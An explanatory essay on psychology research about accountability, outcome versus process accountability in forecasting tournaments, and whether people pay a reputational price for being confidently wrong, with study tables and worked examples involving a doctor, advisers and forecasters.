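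Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. To benefit, people need to respect the audience they answer to, not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. These conditions are often missing at work. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting with staff from advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information their colleagues or clients would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

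If the senior doctor opens the morning meeting by saying he suspects an embolism, the tired doctor has an incentive to agree with him. If she has already written the diagnosis in the patient's notes, she has an incentive to defend it. She is more likely to question her diagnosis if she hears about the meeting before she sees the patient and nobody else gives an opinion first.

### Do people change their minds or only their words?

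Someone who expects criticism may state a more cautious view without believing it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish the effects of accountability on what intelligence analysts say they think from its effects on how they think. An analyst who only softens the wording of a report hasn't checked her opinion, and has described it less accurately to her readers.

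The study of political opinions suggests that both effects can occur at once. People moved towards their audience's views only if they had written down their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be automatic. This suggests that people had tried to see the issue from the listener's point of view and partly persuaded themselves. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift became smaller but didn't disappear. The rest may have been a change in what people were willing to say.

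In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had 77 students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, and then grade it themselves. Students who expected to defend their grades to a prize-winning writing teacher gave themselves an average of 6.31 out of 9, compared with 6.82 for those who expected to remain anonymous. The researchers didn't compare these grades with an independent assessment, so the lower ones may have been more accurate or just more modest. In a later experiment, they found that people who expected someone to evaluate them focused more on their weaknesses, so at least part of the effect seems to involve a change in thinking.

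### When people take too much into account

Even when accountability makes people think harder, they don't necessarily know which evidence to use. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. They told some participants only how many hours a week he studied (3 or 31). Others also read irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful or had never dated anyone for more than two months. Some participants expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview afterwards.

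The table shows how far their predictions were from 3.0, the university average. A larger number means a bolder prediction.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and evidence for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and evidence for the opposite conclusion | 0.18 | 0.08 |

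Irrelevant details moved everyone's predictions closer to the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The details cut the distance from the average by 45% among people who weren't accountable and by 82% among those who were. One accountable participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which might hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed he was superficial.

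Accountable people made bolder predictions than the others when they had several good reasons for them. Accountability therefore didn't simply make people cautious, since caution would have pulled all their predictions towards the average. Accountable people used more of the information but were no better at judging which parts of it mattered.

Some participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't include useless details, although the researchers had warned them in the instructions that the information might not help. Tetlock and Boettger used a second case, about a psychotherapy patient, and again found that accountability increased the dilution effect.

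The same habit of considering more of the evidence helped in Tetlock and Kim's experiment, where a single early impression of a stranger could mislead. Having to answer to others is therefore more likely to help people who tend to overlook relevant evidence than people who already have one good clue among many poor ones. A doctor with a scan that gives a clear answer may do worse if she tries to account for everything else in the patient's file.

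### Standing by a failing decision

Defensive bolstering can lead people to put more money or effort into a failing course of action, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board.

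Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2016) examined in *Pride before the fall* whether overconfident people are especially prone to this. They measured people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions and adjusted for how many they got right. In the first study, 105 students met in small groups and were told that they would later have to justify their investment decisions to one another. By the third round, an investment of €1,000 had an expected return of €860. The more confident students were more willing to continue investing.

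In a second study, students made their decisions privately, and the more confident ones put less money into the failing option. Because this study also used a different investment task, Ronay and colleagues ran a third to compare public and private decisions directly. Students learned that a product they had chosen to develop would probably miss its sales target. Among students who expected to justify themselves to a group, those who were ten percentage points more confident than others with the same test score were about five percentage points more likely to continue developing the product. Among those who decided privately, there was no clear relationship between confidence and continuing.

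A fourth study, with 380 people online, showed a similar pattern. The difference between public and private decisions in that study could have been due to chance, but a combined analysis of all four studies supported it. In the third and fourth studies, having to justify a decision publicly didn't by itself make people more likely to continue. It mattered mainly for overconfident people, apparently because they thought persisting would improve their reputation.

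An audience may not correct overconfidence, because the people who most need to reconsider may find it hardest to do so when others are watching.

### Answering for results or for method

An organisation can hold people accountable for whether they are right or for how they reached their conclusions. Psychologists call these outcome accountability and process accountability. A hospital could judge our doctor by how many of her diagnoses later prove correct, or by whether she considered alternatives and ordered suitable tests.

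Much of the early research favoured process accountability, which seemed to encourage careful thought, while pressure to get results made people anxious or defensive. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews these benefits and points out gaps in the research. Most experiments took place in a single session, on tasks for which researchers already knew the best method.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared answering for results with answering for method over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for one or both. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts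 until the answer was known.

Everyone in the main experiment received 90 minutes of training, which included advice to find out how often similar events had happened before and to review past mistakes. The three groups then received different scores:

- People who answered for results received a Brier score whenever one of their questions was settled.
- People who answered for method received a monthly score. Half of it came from activities that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings of their written explanations by other trained forecasters, who couldn't see the probabilities.
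- People who answered for both received both scores, with equal weight.

All three groups learned how the events they forecast had turned out, so the comparison was more about which kind of performance they had to answer for than about whether they could learn from outcomes.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. They used Brier's original scale, on which someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

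| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Method | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Results | 0.277 |

The gap between answering for method and answering for results was 0.23 standard deviations, and the gap between answering for method and answering for both was 0.15. Individual forecasters differed less. On average, those who answered for method scored 0.018 worse than those who answered for results, and a different measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those who answered for results did better on later ones.

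In a separate comparison, people who answered to nobody scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for people who answered for results. This difference of 0.49 standard deviations is the largest in the study, but it is weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues say the two groups weren't well matched and that they didn't randomly assign people to the group without accountability. That group also got no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained people who answered for results scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones. The lack of feedback might explain much of it.

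Answering for results worked better than answering for method, even though forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in all three groups. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answered for method stayed close to the guidelines and worried about how their thinking would look, while people who answered for results could try different approaches and keep the ones that worked. This would explain why the advantage of answering for results grew over time, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

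The method score may also have been an imperfect target. In earlier years, forecasters who linked to sources tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they were more careful, but adding links doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Forecasters didn't know exactly which activities counted, which limited how much they could raise their scores this way. Among those working alone, 22% of the method group dropped out, compared with 14% of the results group, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

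The tournament suited outcome accountability because it had many clear questions and regular results. Tetlock and Mellers describe how outcome accountability can go wrong elsewhere. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services early to produce steady growth. Intelligence analysts could improve their accuracy scores by forecasting more easy events. A good forecast may also turn out wrong through bad luck, or because it prompts officials to prevent the event. Our doctor may never learn whether a patient she sent home had an embolism, so her hospital can't judge her by results alone.

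A weakness of process accountability is that people can learn to look rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can become a ritual for keeping critics away, or that analysts may focus on impressing their superiors instead of understanding events.

The one clear advantage of answering for method in the tournament was that the writers' explanations helped other forecasters more often. A separate group of forecasters read participants' explanations and could then revise their own forecasts. They made revisions after 10.6% of readings when the writer answered for method, 9.9% when the writer answered for both, and 8.2% when the writer answered only for results. About 85% of these revisions improved accuracy, whichever group the writer belonged to. Explanations from the method group would therefore lead to about 90 improved forecasts per 1,000 readings, compared with about 70 for the results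 group.

Individual forecasters who answered for both their results and their methods were about as accurate as those who answered only for results, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as those of forecasters who answered only for methods. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of the two scores, so a different balance might work better where results take longer to arrive or are harder to interpret.

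## Do people pay a price for being confidently wrong?

Forecasters in a tournament get a score for every question. Most people who give opinions for a living don't, but clients, colleagues and voters may stop trusting them if they are often wrong. This threat to their reputations can improve judgement only if other people penalise misplaced confidence and the penalty changes what the speaker believes, or at least what she claims.

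### Confidence pays at first

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies in which people who overrated their own ability gained higher status in their groups, including groups that stayed together for some time. Overconfident people tend to speak first, dominate the conversation and defer to nobody, and others easily mistake this for competence.

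Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) named the "confidence heuristic", the assumption that more confident advice is better advice. It is a reasonable rule without other information, because people are often more confident when they are right. But it can fail when two people express their confidence differently. A client using it would choose Karl, who says 99% and is right 80% of the time, over a rival who says 85% and is right 85% of the time.

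### Do listeners punish mistakes they know about?

In experiments published in 2007 and 2008, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge imaginary witnesses. A confident witness who turned out to be wrong about one thing lost a lot of credibility, even when testifying about something else, while a witness who had admitted to being unsure lost much less.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found a similar pattern with advisers. In their study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an estimate and a confidence figure from a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-length pictures, and could revise their own estimate. Participants learned the true weight each time. The adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. The table shows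 how credible participants found the adviser at the end. Higher numbers mean more credible.

| Adviser's record | Average confidence 95% | Average confidence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Participants had good reason for this. An adviser who is right 95% of the time when she claims 95% confidence would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million.

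People thought less of an adviser who was confidently wrong than of one who was hesitantly wrong, but they followed both to a similar extent. Sah and colleagues found that, on average, people moved their estimates 84% of the way towards the advice when the adviser had been accurate and 54% when she hadn't. Her confidence made no clear difference. An adviser who earns money whenever clients take her advice might therefore lose little income by sounding confident when she is wrong.

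Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, found no penalty for overconfidence. In three studies, people learned how good the members of a group were at a task. Members who had overrated themselves had no lower status afterwards than those who had judged themselves accurately, and the others still viewed them positively.

### Spoken claims and confident manner

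Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the witness studies and the group studies had looked at different kinds of confidence. The witnesses stated how sure they were, while people in the group studies mostly showed their confidence through posture and tone of voice. Those are easier to disown, because a loud voice doesn't show whether someone is 70% or 95% sure, or which claim they are sure of.

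To test this explanation, they had people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task, such as guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read how the candidates thought they had done in a practice round. The confident one thought he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched the candidates talk only about their backgrounds. The confident one stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had done equally badly (or, in the last experiment below, that both were average), and chose again.

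| Experiment | Chose the confident candidate: stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Confident manner, before | Confident manner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, guessing emotions (444 participants) | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Men, guessing ages (201) | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Women, guessing emotions (311) | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, with manner shown in person (256) | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

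The candidate who had boasted lost his advantage in every experiment, and the one with the confident manner kept it.

The ratings behind these choices suggest that putting a claim into words can help an accurate speaker as well as hurt an inaccurate one. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they wanted each candidate on a scale from 1 to 6. After the results came out, the man who had claimed to do well scored almost the same as the man who had only looked confident (2.80 and 2.82). The cautious men differed more. The one who had said he did badly stayed at 3.19, since he had been right, while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. The women's ratings followed the same pattern. When participants met the candidates in person, however, the man who had claimed to do well fell further than the man who had only looked confident.

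Tenney and colleagues also tested whether people like a confident manner too much to hold it against anyone. They showed 536 people the same silent behaviour, with one candidate nodding and tapping briskly at a tablet and the other hesitating over it. Half the participants believed the candidates were taking the emotion test, and the rest believed they were rating products online. After learning that both candidates had done badly on the emotion test, 63% of the product group chose the confident man, compared with 47% of the test group. His manner was identical in both conditions, so the difference depended on whether people could connect it to a claim that had proved false.

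In another experiment, both candidates got poor results and then denied ever having been confident. Participants found this fairly believable from the man who had only looked confident (3.63 out of 6), but not from the man who had said he was confident (2.33).

### When listeners have to pay to find out

All these listeners learned the truth without effort. In a second study, of 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants free feedback about the adviser's accuracy and others none. A third group could buy feedback with one prize-draw ticket before each of five photographs.

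With no feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the estimates were right. People who could buy feedback bought it about 32% of the time when the adviser was hesitant, but only 13% of the time when she was confident. The confident adviser was again much more persuasive among people who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. People who buy feedback may be more sceptical to begin with, however.

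An overconfident adviser therefore gains twice. Her confidence makes people more likely to follow her and less likely to check whether they should.

### Do advisers adapt when clients punish them?

If customers reward confidence and rarely punish mistakes, advisers have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Radzevick and Moore (2011) concluded that customers are "getting what they paid for". On this view, advisers should become more careful once customers punish overconfidence.

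Van Zant, in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this prediction with 216 people. Each person saw a year of monthly prices for each of ten shares, forecast whether the share would be above or below a given price a month later, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Some kept their forecasts private. Others acted as advisers and earned a raffle ticket each time a client paid to see their forecast.

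The client, a computer program based on the choices of 101 real people, favoured confident advisers in the first round. After that, each percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the adviser's odds of being hired next time by 5%. An adviser who had just been wrong at 90% confidence had about a fifth of the odds of one who had been wrong at 60%.

Advisers were still more overconfident than people who kept their predictions private, and the difference remained in the tenth round. After a wrong prediction, the private group became less confident and the advisers didn't, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

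Advisers had only ten rounds to learn from, and the client's decisions were partly random. Van Zant acknowledges that advisers might learn from stronger or more consistent penalties. Only 16 advisers saw a very strong link between overconfidence and losing the client, too few to show whether they adapted. But outside a laboratory, few clients judge an adviser ten times in quick succession.

The audience also accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence. Participants were right 53% of the time, while the reported averages imply that advisers were about 82% confident and the private group about 79%. Even if a penalty had removed everything the audience added, advisers would still have been about 26 points too confident.

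### Do people believe their own exaggerations?

A penalty might deter someone who knows she is exaggerating, but it is less likely to affect someone who believes what she says. In a second study, Van Zant had 362 people make predictions as advisers. They then privately rated their confidence in predictions about the same shares, with a reward for honest reporting based on the Brier score. Half the participants completed a sentence about themselves ("There is a __% chance that I can accurately tell you..."), and half completed one about the share price.

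When acting as advisers, people reported higher confidence if the sentence was about their own accuracy. In private, the wording made no clear difference. People whose sentence was about themselves reported less confidence in private, which suggests that they had knowingly inflated it as advisers.

This is good evidence of deliberate exaggeration but weaker evidence against self-deception. Everyone in the study had acted as an adviser first, so if that role had inflated everyone's private beliefs equally, comparing the two wordings wouldn't reveal it.

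Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively. In two experiments with 688 people, participants took a demanding test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated their own performance, and those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident. The researchers also used imprecise feedback to raise some people's confidence, and these people became more persuasive.

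Both results can be right, since people may convince themselves of part of an exaggeration and knowingly add the rest. The tasks also differed, and it is probably easier to convince yourself that you are clever than that a particular share will rise.

Any penalty for being wrong has less effect on people who are sincerely overconfident. Karl thinks he is almost never wrong, so he would ignore a threat to his reputation, just as he would answer every question on a test that deducts points for mistakes.

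Large sums of money don't necessarily help either. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that often mislead people, including ones like the bat-and-ball problem. Some students could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer. They spent about 40% longer on the problems than students with ordinary stakes, but did only slightly better, if at all. The study tested reasoning rather than confidence, but it suggests that people try harder when the stakes are high without learning where they went wrong, since they can apply a wrong rule very carefully.

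### Overconfidence spreads

People also learn from those around them how confident to be. *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) gives the example of the energy company Enron, whose staff, according to a former employee, thought they were smarter than everybody else. Such a company might just attract overconfident people, so the researchers randomly assigned people to work in pairs. Partners came to overrate their own rank to a similar degree.

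In a more controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident, but only when those peers belonged to their own group. People could instead have become less confident, since other research has found that they often respond to a dominant person by becoming more submissive. The effect lasted for days, carried over to different tasks and spread from one person to a second and then a third. People didn't report noticing it.

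This weakens the penalty where people might most expect it to work. If the doctor's colleagues have become as sure of themselves as she is, they have less reason to question her, and their confidence isn't independent evidence that hers is justified. Cheng and colleagues warn that such groups have too few doubters to stop a risky decision.

### When does the penalty work?

Being confidently wrong can damage a person's reputation only if the claim was clear enough to prove wrong, listeners learn that it was wrong, and they remember who made it. The penalty is weaker when any of these conditions is only partly met.

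Suppose a consultant gains £10,000 of extra work each time she sounds certain, is wrong 40% of the time, and would lose £50,000 if a client held a mistake against her. Let $c$ be the probability that the claim is checkable, $d$ the probability that an error in a checkable claim comes to light, and $r$ the probability that the client then remembers whose it was. Her expected loss per claim is

$$0.4\times c\times d\times r\times £50{,}000.$$

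If all three are certain to happen, she expects to lose £20,000, so exaggerating her confidence doesn't pay. If each has a probability of 80%, her expected loss falls to £10,240, barely more than she gains. At 70% it is £6,860, so exaggerating pays, even though her clients catch errors fairly often and punish them severely.

Pundits can avoid the penalty for being wrong by being too vague to check. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A pundit who uses such a phrase can claim foresight if the attack happens, and if it doesn't, she can say she only called it possible. Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, found that the experts most in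 demand with the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

A forecaster with public scores has to give a probability and a date. If she says there is an 80% chance of a ceasefire by 1 June and none happens, her Brier penalty is 0.64, and anyone can look it up. The record also protects her from unfair punishment, because listeners who remember only striking failures will punish calibrated forecasters too. Suppose listeners wonder whether her 90% claims are right 90% of the time or only 60%. If they hear about a single mistake, the odds that she is overconfident rise fourfold, because an overconfident forecaster is four times as likely to get a given claim wrong. If they instead see all ten of her claims, nine of them right, the odds fall to about a tenth of their starting value.

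Publishing scores can also encourage forecasters to exaggerate if only first place matters, even though the Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% ties with all the others, but if she says 100%, she has a 70% chance of beating them.

### Hedging and silence

Penalties can also make people claim less confidence than they have. Van Zant's simulated client, for example, penalised confidence in wrong predictions but, after the first round, gave no credit for confidence in right ones. An adviser who understood this would have said 50% from then on, whatever she believed. That answer was about right for people who were correct 53% of the time, but an expert would have had the same reason to hide what she knew. The Brier score avoids this problem because it also rewards justified confidence.

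Listeners seem fairly tolerant of people who understate their confidence. In the second study by Sah and colleagues, advisers who were right every time but only about 30% confident were almost as credible as those who were right and 95% confident. When the candidates in one of Tenney and colleagues' experiments turned out to be average, the one who had said he was probably below average became more popular. But before the results come out, people prefer the confident candidate. A speaker who cares only about her reputation should therefore sound certain unless someone will check her claims, in which case she should sound modest.

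Saying nothing may be even safer. A doctor who would lose nine times as much respect for a wrong suggestion as she would gain for a right one should speak only when she is more than 90% sure. The same rule applies on a test that deducts points for mistakes. If she were 80% sure, she would keep a probably correct diagnosis to herself, and her colleagues couldn't test it. A hospital that punishes confident mistakes also gives its doctors a reason to hide them, which stops anyone from using those mistakes to correct their judgement.
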